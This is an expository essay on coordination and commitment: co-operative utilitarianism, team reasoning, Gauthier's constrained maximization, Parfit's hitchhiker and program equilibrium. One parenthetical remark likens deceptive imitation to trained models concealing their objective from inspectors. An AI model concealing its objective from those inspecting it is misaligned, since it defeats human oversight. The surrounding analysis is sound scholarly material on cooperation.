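Regan's own proposal is *co-operative utilitarianism*, which says that each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating in producing the best consequences possible given the behaviour of non-co-operators. In outline, an agent following it does five things.

1. The agent holds itself ready to take part in a joint effort, whoever else turns out to be involved.
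2. It identifies the others who are willing and able to take part. They must understand the situation and must themselves correctly identify who else is available.
3. It finds out how everyone outside this group is behaving, or would respond to what the group does.
4. It works out the best plan for the group, given that behaviour.
5. It does its own part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both succeed in this, they push. If Poof is selfish and isn't going to push, Whiff leaves him out of the group and holds back, which is the best plan for a group of one and secures 6. He would also hold back under act-utilitarianism. The theories differ when both agents are willing, because under act-utilitarianism each treats the other's behaviour as a fixed circumstance, "on a par with the winds and the tides", while under co-operative utilitarianism they choose as a group.

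Transparency matters at the second step. Regan describes a Poof who wants the best outcome and understands the buttons, but mistakenly believes that Whiff is selfish and won't push. This Poof doesn't push, and Whiff can do no better than not pushing either. Both have the right objective, but if Whiff could inspect only Poof's objective, he would take Poof for a partner, push, and get 0. Whiff needs to know that Poof is following the procedure, which includes counting Whiff as a co-operator, and Poof needs to know the same about Whiff.

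This could go on forever, since Poof might be wrong about what Whiff believes about Poof, and so on. Regan thinks a finite set of beliefs is enough. Each agent must be well motivated, understand the situation, and know that the same is true of the other. Beyond that, they need no beliefs about each other's beliefs, as long as they have no false ones.

In Regan's account, if Poof has made no mistakes in the earlier steps, it is enough for Whiff to know that Poof will act on the plan Poof thinks best, without predicting that Poof will push. This is useful to an inspector, who may be able to see how Poof will go about deciding before Poof has decided anything. But co-operative utilitarianism does not tell agents how to get this information. An agent satisfies the theory by having correct beliefs about the others, whether they came from inspection, long acquaintance or a lucky guess.

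### Whether the procedure goes round in a circle

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar before Regan. He thought that before following a useful practice that many people don't follow, such as keeping promises, one should ask whether it would do enough good if only the sufficiently moral people followed it. According to Regan, Jonathan Harrison dismissed this idea as either circular or self-contradictory. The idea can seem circular because whether Whiff should count Poof as a co-operator depends on whether Poof has correctly identified the co-operators. That depends on whether Whiff is a co-operator, which in turn depends on whether Whiff has correctly identified Poof.

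Regan responds to the charge by testing several versions of the procedure. In the simplest, each agent checks only that the other is willing. Suppose Poof is willing but gets the plan wrong and thinks that Whiff alone should push. Whiff follows the procedure perfectly, pushes alone, and the value is 0. If each agent also checked the other's earlier work, this mistake would be caught, but Poof might then make his first mistake while checking, by wrongly concluding that Whiff had slipped up. Another step could check the checking, and so on without end. A step that checked for mistakes made in that same step would be circular, because nobody could say what it required of Whiff without first knowing what it required of Poof, and vice versa.

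In his solution, each agent starts by treating everyone as a possible co-operator, then removes those who will not act on their own conclusions or will break off the procedure improperly. It works out the best plan for those who remain, removes anyone who has made a mistake at an earlier step, and repeats the process with the smaller group. Once it finds no more mistakes, it checks whether anyone still in the group is going to repeat the process. If so, it repeats the process too, and removes those who are not repeating it. If everyone else is stopping, it stops and does its part in the plan.

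No step here asks whether another agent is getting that same step right. Whiff asks whether Poof's earlier work was correct, and then simply whether Poof goes round again, which is a question about what Poof does. The circle is therefore broken. Agents who apply the procedure correctly remove only those who have made mistakes, so they never remove one another, and they end with the same group and the same plan. Regan also proves that they finish in a finite number of steps. (Logicians deal with a similar circle differently, in the case of programs that try to prove things about each other.)

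This answers Harrison's charge as a matter of logic, but does less to show how two agents would actually come to co-operate. Regan admits that the procedure does not specify when the group should stop. If Whiff and Poof have made no mistakes, both may stop now or both may go round again, but one must not stop while the other continues. He notes that this resembles the original problem with the buttons, but thinks it harmless because agents who succeed produce the best outcome wherever they stop. However, an agent who stops at the wrong moment counts as having failed to follow the procedure. The guarantee therefore covers only agents who have already managed to stop together, and they still need some way of doing so.

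Agents may also use up value in finding out about each other. Regan's test of success counts the consequences of the acts chosen but leaves out any other consequences of the procedure. He acknowledges this and thinks it damages his case only slightly, but in practice it could matter a good deal. If Whiff and Poof had to use up 5 units of value to check each other, they would push and be left with 5, when they could have sat still and had 6.

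### Asking what "we" should do

Economists know the problem of Whiff and Poof as the Hi-Lo game. Two players each choose "high" or "low", and both get a larger prize if both choose high, a smaller one if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that we cannot deduce that perfectly rational players will choose high, even if they have common knowledge of their rationality (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on). We can deduce only that each will choose whatever they expect the other to choose.

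According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a theory for games like this. An individual reasoner asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what the other player will do, whereas a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" In Bacharach's definition, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a team reasoner works out the best feasible combination of actions for everyone in the team and then does her part in it. For Whiff and Poof, the best combination is for both to push.

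Gold and Sugden, who list Regan among the theory's forerunners, state this as an inference with explicit premises. It must be common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the group as a single agent with a single aim. It must also be common knowledge that each member wants to maximize the same measure of success, and that one particular combination of acts would do so. Each member can then conclude that they should do their part in that combination.

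A shared objective establishes only what counts as success. Whiff could know that Poof wants what he wants and still not know whether Poof thinks of the two of them as one agent. *What Is Team Reasoning?* reports Sugden's view that taking oneself to be a member of a team means reasoning in this way and holding certain beliefs about whether the others do. The simple form of the inference also yields no conclusion if some members don't identify with the group. Regan's procedure gives more guidance in that case because it has the willing members plan around the rest.

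Gold and Sugden report a suspicion that team reasoning is just individual reasoning by people who care about the group. The case of Whiff and Poof is a good reply, because they care only about the joint result and individual reasoning still leaves them with two equilibria. A second suspicion is that team reasoning isn't reasoning at all. Setting out the premises partly answers this, but the inference starts from the premise that the players identify with the group and gives an individual reasoner no argument for doing so. Other critics object to treating the average of the members' personal payoffs as the team's interest. This is a serious question when the members' payoffs differ, but it doesn't arise for Whiff and Poof.

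Experiments on Hi-Lo do not clearly show that players use team reasoning. *Testing team reasoning* notes that there have been few such experiments, and that virtually all the players chose high. They may have been team reasoners, but a player who treated the other's choice as a coin toss would also choose high. Gold and Sugden accept that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict high more often than low, but they find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by a failure of rationality. Regan's uneven table would distinguish the two explanations better, since two team reasoners would both push and get 10, while two players who each treated the other's choice as a coin toss would get 5.

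Gold and Sugden also apply the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In anonymous one-shot experiments played for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate, and team reasoning could explain why. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who goes back to asking "What should I do?" gains by defecting, whereas Whiff has no incentive to deviate once he expects Poof to push.

### What the two agents still need to know

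If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing 6(1 − p), so pushing is better when p is above 3/8. Whiff can't infer from their shared objective whether p is above 3/8. But if he knows that Poof reasons as a member of a team, or follows Regan's procedure, and that Poof knows the same about him, p is close to 1.

Agents who share a way of reasoning can still fail to coordinate when several plans are equally good. In Lewis's example with red and green buttons, matching on red is as good as matching on green, so a team reasoner has no single best combination to do her part in. Regan can extend his procedure to such ties by having everyone pick one of the best plans and try again until their picks agree, but he concedes that this is not remotely practical in most cases. The agents would do better with a plan that stands out to both of them,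 perhaps because they both pressed red last time or because a message has just named red. A plan that stands out can also be enough for Whiff and Poof to coordinate without any special way of reasoning, for example if they both push because they have always pushed before.

Whiff and Poof don't have to promise anything for this to work. Regan supposes that they meet beforehand and agree to push. If Poof then breaks the agreement, Whiff should break it too, since pushing alone would produce 0. Both can therefore break the agreement and still satisfy act-utilitarianism. As with Gibbard's tennis players, the agreement helps only if it leads each to expect the other to do as agreed, and a known procedure or a familiar plan would create that expectation just as well.

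## Visible dispositions among agents with different objectives

Unlike Whiff and Poof, an agent in the base game can gain by making its counterpart worse off, so the counterpart has to know what the agent will do when it would gain by defecting. Philosophers have asked whether such an agent would do better with a different *disposition* (a settled way of choosing) if others could see which disposition it had.

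### The driver in the desert

In 1984, Derek Parfit described the best-known case, which philosophers now call Parfit's hitchhiker. He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a large reward for a lift home but can't pay until they arrive. He is *transparent*, meaning that he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he won't pay. The driver can see this too, and leaves him there for the night.

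The traveller is in B's position in the dataset case, except that the driver can read him. With the same numbers as before, the traveller ends up with 2 if the driver sees that he would pay, and with 0 if the driver sees that he would not. A free ride would be worth 3 to him, but it is never available.

Parfit argues that the stranded driver can't simply decide to pay, even though deciding would get him home, because he knows he will not pay. He would first have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

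### Constrained maximizers

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents would make this change. He was answering Hobbes's "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Gauthier compares two dispositions, and *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) restates the comparison step by step. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs and the result would be nearly fair and nearly as good as possible. She acts as a straightforward maximizer would toward anyone she believes is one. She need not care how well anyone else does.

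Among transparent agents, a constrained maximizer does better in the base game than a straightforward one. Suppose a share r of the other agents are constrained maximizers. They can see what each agent is, so they cooperate with the constrained maximizer, which averages 2r, but not with the straightforward one, which gets 0 from everybody. A simple argument against constraint says the straightforward maximizer would average 3r, getting 3 from each constrained maximizer and 0 from everyone else. Gauthier replies that this assumes constrained maximizers would cooperate with it even when they can see what it is.

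Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, notes that Richmond Campbell and Edward McClennen accepted this reasoning for transparent agents, but he rejects it. If transparency links the two agents' acts, so that each cooperates only if the other does, a straightforward maximizer will cooperate too, because its real choice is between payoffs of 2 and 0. If their acts are not linked, a constrained maximizer will defect as well. Haji concludes that the constrained maximizer does no better than the straightforward one in either case.

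This leaves out the case Gauthier seems to need, in which A can see B's standing disposition, and that disposition is fixed before either of them acts. If B is a straightforward maximizer, it would gain by defecting, since A's act no longer depends on B's. A foresees this and defects. If B is visibly a constrained maximizer, A can cooperate.

### When others can see only part of the truth

People are what Gauthier calls *translucent*. Others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork", whereas they could learn nothing about the dispositions of an *opaque* person and would know those of a transparent one. Whether constraint benefits people then depends on how often they judge each other's dispositions correctly.

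He scales the payoffs so that defecting against a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′, and cooperating with a defector 0. As before, r is the share of constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, with probability q it recognises her, goes unrecognised itself, and exploits her. In all other meetings both sides defect.

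Each agent can therefore expect u′, plus or minus whatever the exceptions bring. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ with probability rp and loses u′ with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ with probability rq. Constraint has the higher expected payoff when

rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′ > rq(1 − u′).

Moving the loss to the right-hand side and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

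p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains with what cooperators gain. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Adding 1 to every payoff in the base game and dividing by 4 puts the payoffs on this scale, with u″ = 3/4 and u′ = 1/4. The condition becomes p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r). So p must be more than twice q if half the population is constrained, more than six times q if only a tenth is, and more than one and a half times q even if almost everyone is.

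Gauthier leaves out the case where a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and defects while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation and considers what values the probabilities can take.

Suppose a constrained maximizer recognises another with probability a, independently of whether the other recognises her, and mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one with probability b. Two constrained maximizers then both cooperate with probability a². Gauthier's formula gives each of them an expected payoff of 1/4 + a²/2, but the full calculation gives 1/4 + a/2. The results differ because when only one recognises the other, their payoffs are 1 and 0, which average 1/2, whereas Gauthier's formula counts 1/4 for each. In a population that is half constrained, constrained maximizers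 therefore do better than straightforward ones when a is more than 2b, which is easier to satisfy than Gauthier's requirement that a² be more than 2b. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.35, they do better on the full calculation but not on Gauthier's.

Opaque agents can only guess at each other's dispositions, so a equals b, and constraint never pays in this game. (Formal models of partial transparency ask a similar question about programs.)

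*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the word "translucent" slightly differently. Its players believe that others may notice a *change* of strategy, as when a player who decides to defect looks guilty. Game theory normally assumes that A's beliefs about B stay the same when A considers switching, but the definition of a best response in an earlier version of the paper (2014) lets those beliefs change. Suppose A is sure that B will cooperate unless B notices A switching to defection, in which case B will defect too. A gets 2 if both cooperate, 3 if it defects unnoticed and 0 if both defect. If B notices with probability α, A expects 3(1 − α) from switching, so it cooperates when α is above 1/3.

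Capraro and Halpern use this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments, and it has the advantage that A can remain an ordinary outcome-maximizer. But it wouldn't help Parfit's traveller, because the driver has already taken him home by the time he changes his mind about paying.

### Whether imitation would pay better

A straightforward maximizer who could pass for a constrained one would do best of all, because the driver would take him home and he would keep the reward he promised. Parfit points out that an agent that only appears trustworthy has a reason to keep most of its promises and break only those it can break in secret, so he might also be hard to catch.

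In Gauthier's formula, better imitation means a higher q. Rearranging his condition for the base game shows that, when p is greater than q, constraint is the better strategy only if r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population, exceeds q/[2(p − q)]. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, that share must be more than half. If imitators improve until q reaches 0.6, the required share exceeds 1, so constraint is not the better strategy even when everyone else is constrained.

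Gauthier first replies by assuming that agents are transparent. This makes imitation impossible, but most real agents are not transparent. He then argues that translucent agents must learn to detect insincerity, and that if constraint seems irrational, the irrational thing is to neglect this skill. If better detection lowers q to 0.1 while p stays at 0.8, constraint is the better strategy once more than one agent in fourteen is constrained.

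But straightforward maximizers have just as good a reason to practise deception, and nothing in Gauthier's argument shows that detection will stay ahead. (Researchers who inspect trained models face the same contest if a model can conceal its objective.)

### Adopting a disposition and acting on it

Suppose the traveller can't fake anything and really does become someone who pays. He is now at home, the driver is waiting, and paying will do him no good. Is it rational for him to pay?

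Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the difficulty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they have the intention at midnight, the money will be in their account the next morning, whether or not they later drink. They therefore have an excellent reason to form the intention, but when the afternoon comes they will have no reason to drink. If they can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how they can sincerely intend to drink.

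Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, divides Gauthier's problem in the same way. Suppose A and B show each other their dispositions, then A acts, then B. Before A acts, B's best disposition is to cooperate with similar agents, because this leads A to cooperate. Once A has acted, B's best disposition is to defect. If B should act on whichever disposition is best for it at the time, it should then switch and defect. A can foresee this, so B's earlier disposition gives A no assurance that B will cooperate.

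Gauthier answers by judging dispositions first and acts second. In a passage Haji quotes, he counts a disposition as rational if the choices it leads to can be expected to yield at least as much as those of any alternative. He then adds that "If one's dispositions to choose are rational, then surely one's choices are also rational." On this view, an agent that drops its constraint whenever doing so is to its advantage was never a constrained maximizer, and transparent counterparts would have seen that. This approach answers part of Macintosh's objection because it compares B's disposition with the alternatives instead of reassessing B's choice after A has acted.

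Haji objects that Gauthier merely asserts the step from rational dispositions to rational choices. An agent that adopts constraint because doing so maximizes its payoff knows that it will later have to pass up gains. Haji asks why maximizing when it adopts the constraint should matter more than maximizing each time it chooses. Haji also rejects McClennen's related view, *resolute choice*, on which an agent can rationally carry out a plan because it was the best plan to adopt.

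Parfit gives a counterexample to the general principle. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats and torture no longer move him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make it rational for the man to harm himself or his children, as he may do while the drug's effects last.

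This seems right, and it makes Gauthier's claim about rational acts hard to defend. The driver, however, wants to know whether the traveller will pay, and would be just as well served if paying were irrational. Macintosh accepts that an *irrevocable* disposition would benefit an agent by guaranteeing its cooperation to similar agents, but objects that it would force the agent to cooperate without making cooperation rational. For agents who need to rely on each other, whether cooperation is rational matters less than whether an agent can drop its disposition after its counterpart has acted.

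Macintosh's own solution is for the agent to replace its preferences before the game with new ones, under which cooperating with similar agents is the best choice. If each agent prefers to cooperate only if the other already prefers to cooperate, neither has the preference the other requires, a problem Macintosh credits to Campbell. The new preferences therefore begin with a list of agents to defect against, including anyone likely to defect and anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally, and place mutual cooperation next.

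An agent with these preferences still maximizes outcomes, but it has a different objective. When it is time to cooperate, it has no old preference that would give it a reason to change back. Someone could also learn more by inspecting its objective than by inspecting that of a constrained maximizer, which still prefers to defect against a cooperator.

### When both agents are choosing

Gauthier's condition determines which disposition one agent should adopt when r is already fixed. Franssen argues that this describes a single actor entering a population of people who follow rules rather than choose rationally. He finds that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

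Part of the difficulty appears when A and B each choose a disposition, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The table gives their expected payoffs on Gauthier's scale, with A's first.

| | B becomes constrained | B stays straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **A becomes constrained** | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| **A stays straightforward** | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25 |

As with Whiff and Poof, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both agents become constrained and one where both stay straightforward, and both agents prefer the same one. A should become constrained only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 1/6.

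With perfect transparency, p is 1 and q is 0, so A risks nothing by becoming constrained. If B stays straightforward, A sees this, defects and gets 0.25, which is what it would have had anyway.

### Danielson's programs

A disposition that depends on another agent's disposition may also fail to determine what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one player who does whatever the other does, while the other does the opposite of the first. No pair of acts satisfies both rules. If both players imitate each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules.

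Nigel Howard avoided the problem by arranging conditional strategies in levels. At the first level, the players choose between cooperating and defecting. At the second, one player can choose a rule that responds to the other's act, and at the third, the other player can choose a rule that responds to that rule. From the third level on, there is always an equilibrium in which both cooperate. But Howard's scheme doesn't explain how players would agree on a level, or why a player who has shown an intention would carry it out.

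Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) replaces dispositions with computer programs that can read and run each other. A program that plays once does not reconsider its rule after its counterpart has committed itself, unless its designer makes it do so. Danielson could therefore set aside whether acting on a disposition is rational and ask which programs do well. One of his programs approximates constrained maximization by cooperating if the other would cooperate in return. Another approximates what he calls *reciprocal cooperation* by cooperating only if the other would both return cooperation and defect in response to defection.

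Using the base game's payoffs, the results the encyclopedia describes look like this. Each cell shows what the program on the left gets.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

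The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the constrained maximizer against every program here, and does better against a program that always cooperates, because it exploits that program. This is a problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that self-interest supports moral constraint. An agent that adopts whichever disposition scores highest would cooperate only with agents able to retaliate.

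The ranking depends on which programs are in the table, however, and there is no complete list of programs to test against. Some pairs also never reach a decision, because each keeps running the other in order to find out what it will do. Danielson's two programs cooperate with copies of themselves only because he wrote them as approximations: a literal version of either rule might never finish working out its move against its own copy. (The theory of program equilibrium asks instead which pairs of programs are stable.)

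## Conditional commitments written as programs

The theory of program equilibrium concerns which pairs of programs are stable when players can choose any program in an agreed language, rather than one from Danielson's short list. Several researchers arrived at the idea separately. R. P. McAfee set out the basic result in an unpublished article in 1984. J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard who arranged conditional strategies in levels) reached it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), after K. G. Binmore suggested studying players who have their own programs, coded as numbers, written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz named the idea and proved a general theorem about it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

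### The program game

In a *program game*, A and B each submit a program instead of choosing an act directly. Each program receives the text of the other program and outputs an act in the base game, which determines the payoffs as usual. A program may ignore what it reads and always cooperate or always defect, so the players can still do everything they could do in the base game.

Every program has to reach a decision whatever program it meets. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops. He also gives anyone who submits a faulty program a payoff worse than any in the base game.

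Write run(P, Q) for the act that program P outputs after reading program Q. If A submits P and B submits Q, A's payoff U_A(P, Q) is its payoff in the base game when A does run(P, Q) and B does run(Q, P). B's payoff U_B(P, Q) comes from the same pair of acts. The programs P and Q form a *program equilibrium* if

U_A(P, Q) ≥ U_A(P′, Q) for every program P′, and U_B(P, Q) ≥ U_B(P, Q′) for every program Q′.

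A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. In the base game, defecting dominates cooperating because A compares its options while holding B's act fixed. In the program game, A holds B's program fixed, but B's act can depend on which program A submits, so the dominance argument no longer applies.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Caspar Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that all the early papers found the same simple program. Howard called it MIRROR, and later writers call it CliqueBot. Here it will be M:

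*If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If A and B both submit M, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If A submits a different program, B's M detects the difference and defects. A then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. A therefore gets at most 0 by deviating, compared with 2 for submitting M, and the same is true for B. Two copies of M are thus a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the base game.

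M is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its counterpart defects. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too. The table shows how M does against the two simplest programs, with A's payoff first.

| | B always cooperates | B always defects | B submits M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **A always defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
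| **A submits M** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

M can't store a complete copy of itself to compare with the other text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing M as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other text starts with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard prints a short working version in BASIC, while Tennenholtz's language lets each program refer to its own text.

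Howard also imagines a tournament with five copies of M and five programs that always defect. Each program plays every other program once. With the base game's payoffs, each M scores 8, from its four games against other copies, and each defector scores 0. A single M among defectors would also score 0, so the first person to submit M loses nothing by it. An act-utilitarian who starts keeping agreements in a society that ignores them can lose by doing so.

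Howard responds to the possible objection that two identical programs are really one player, so no game takes place. He says M could compare only the part of each program that decides what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two programs could then differ in everything else, including their records of past games, provided this part does not use those records. He adds that one could write two programs that recognise and cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

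### Choosing between equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. If B's program always defects, nothing A submits can earn more than 0, so A may as well submit a program that always defects too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that any equilibrium of the base game in which the players choose definite acts is also a program equilibrium when they submit programs that always perform those acts.

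A and B therefore have to settle on one of two equilibria, as Whiff and Poof did, but trying for the better one is less risky for them than it was for Whiff and Poof. Whiff got 0 instead of 6 if he pushed alone, whereas a player who submits M gets at least 0 whatever the other submits.

The agents can also talk before they submit their programs. Unlike B's promise in the dataset case, what they say can be evidence. If A announces that it will submit M and sends B the text, A gains nothing by submitting something else, because B's copy of M would defect. B therefore has good reason to believe the announcement.

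### Enforcing an outcome by punishment

M enforces mutual cooperation by defecting against every other program. Tennenholtz generalises this to any game with finitely many players and acts. The punishment sets a limit on what the players can enforce, which depends on each player's *security level*. (Tennenholtz calls it the threat point.) This is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when it responds as well as it can to what they do. For player i,

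vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and uᵢ is i's payoff. Strategies may be *mixed*, meaning that they choose among acts at random with fixed probabilities. In the base game, if B cooperates with probability c, A's best response is to defect, which gives it 3c. B can reduce this to 0 by always defecting, so A's security level is 0, and so is B's.

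Tennenholtz proves that players can receive a given set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they could obtain those payoffs by each choosing a strategy independently and every player gets at least its security level. Theorists call this a *folk theorem*, after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it.

Two players can enforce a chosen outcome in a game by both submitting the same program, which contains the agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each. The program runs in three steps.

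1. It looks up which player it is acting for.
2. It compares the other player's program with its own text. If they differ, it plays the punishment that holds the other player to its security level.
3. If they match, it plays its own player's part in the agreed outcome.

Suppose the agreed outcome in the base game is that B always cooperates and A cooperates half the time. A then gets 2.5 on average and B gets 0.5. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 0. A cannot gain by changing its program either, so the outcome is stable even though A gets five times as much as B. The same method can support much harsher terms, including some that rest on threats, but it cannot push B below 0, because B could then do better with a program that always defects.

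With more than two players, the program punishes the first player on its list whose text differs. This deters any one player from deviating, but the theorem does not cover players who change their programs together.

The grim trigger rule punishes a defector only after the defector has received the payoff of 3. A program that reads its counterpart before acting can punish defection in the same round, so the defector never gets the 3 and the players don't need to interact again.

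### Sharing gains by a joint lottery

Two players who randomise independently cannot reach some outcomes that would suit them both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an example in which each player chooses whether to fight or relinquish.

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's security level is 2. They do best by tossing a coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes, which gives each an average of 5. If instead each fights independently with probability f, each gets an average of 2f² + 10f(1 − f). The maximum is 3.125, when f is 5/8, which is less than 5 because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish.

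Kalai and colleagues show how the players can toss the coin without a third party. Each player submits a *commitment device* with three parts: a plan for the lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the two plans are the same, the devices add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Suppose both plans say that A fights alone if the result is below 0.5, and B fights alone otherwise. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the result is 0.3 and A fights. If B picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever A picks, so A cannot bias the lottery. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallback acts. With "fight" as the fallback, a player who changes the plan gets at most 2 instead of 5.

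Kalai and colleagues prove that commitment devices can make any lottery over the outcomes of a finite two-player game an equilibrium, if the lottery gives each player at least its security level. One set of devices is enough for all these lotteries, but the set is infinite and excludes devices that would let one player choose its number in response to the other's. Kalai and colleagues present the devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether they would be natural to use in practice.

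The number of possible agreements makes it hard for players to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same contract. They would be unlikely to choose the same one without talking, but non-binding talk would probably be enough for them to coordinate.

### Where the commitment comes from

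An agent that maximizes outcomes can submit M and still be a maximizer. If A expects B to submit M, A gets the best outcome by submitting M too. After that, A has no further choice to make, and M does not compare the payoffs 2 and 3 before it acts. Filan remarks that programs like this do not calculate expected utility at all, because their responses are hard-coded.

The program game avoids Gauthier's difficulty about whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition, because the agent that maximizes chooses before the acts take place, and a program that maximizes nothing carries them out. In the dataset case, B could put the computing time under the control of a program that releases it when A delivers the dataset. A could read the program and then deliver, just as it could if a third party held the computing time.

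*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes Tennenholtz's result as an extreme example of what greater transparency and greater ability to commit can achieve. The result needs both. Suppose that B submits M but can override it when it acts, so its program is at best a forecast of what B will do. A's M reads B's M and cooperates. B gets 2 by letting its program run and 3 by overriding it, so it overrides. If A knows this in advance, it has no reason to submit a program that cooperates with B, and both get 0.

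The result is different if the program B submits contains the override. Its text is no longer M, so A's M defects and B gets 0. Removing the override before submitting would raise B's payoff to 2. Transparency gives B a reason to bind itself, but B still needs a way to do so.

An agent that stays free to choose can lose the other side's cooperation, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. A divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or act alone. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers, and tough ones never cooperate. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other option, whatever the other spouse does. A flexible lawyer will not cooperate with a spouse who acts alone, even one who is going to cooperate, because the lawyer cannot tell what an uncommitted person will do. An agent that can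 override its program is in the same position, however cooperative the program looks.

A may also be unsure whether B can override. Suppose B submits M in either case, and A puts the probability of an override at e. A then expects 2(1 − e) − e, or 2 − 3e, from submitting M, and 0 from a program that always defects, so M is better as long as e is below 2/3.

Economists have disagreed about whether a commitment can affect a game when the other side cannot see it. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly delegating a decision to an agent could not really change the game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, secret delegation could change the payoffs drastically.

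Oesterheld's example of a program game in practice is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. A second charity could read the code and make its own donations depend on it. The second charity would also need to know that the first charity's staff cannot change a payment after the second has sent its money.

### Programs that differ only in their wording

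Howard noticed that anyone could add a few spaces to his program and get a new one that recognises only its own copies. Programs that differ only in their spacing would then defect against each other. He compares this to people who cooperate within their own group but not with nearly identical outsiders. In Oesterheld's example, one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", and the two programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this sort of reason.

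The two programmers intended the same thing, but, as Filan points out, their programs behave slightly differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. M can also fail to cooperate with a program that behaves exactly as it does. Suppose a program N has a different text from M but cooperates if and only if its counterpart's text is M's. N and M respond identically to every counterpart, but when they meet, N cooperates and M defects, because N's text is not M's.

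An obvious remedy is to compare what programs do instead of how they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, consider the rule "cooperate if the other program has the same behaviour as this one". They point out that whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can give the right answer for every pair. A method can still work if the language is restricted, and they develop a language in which strategies are simple decision trees.

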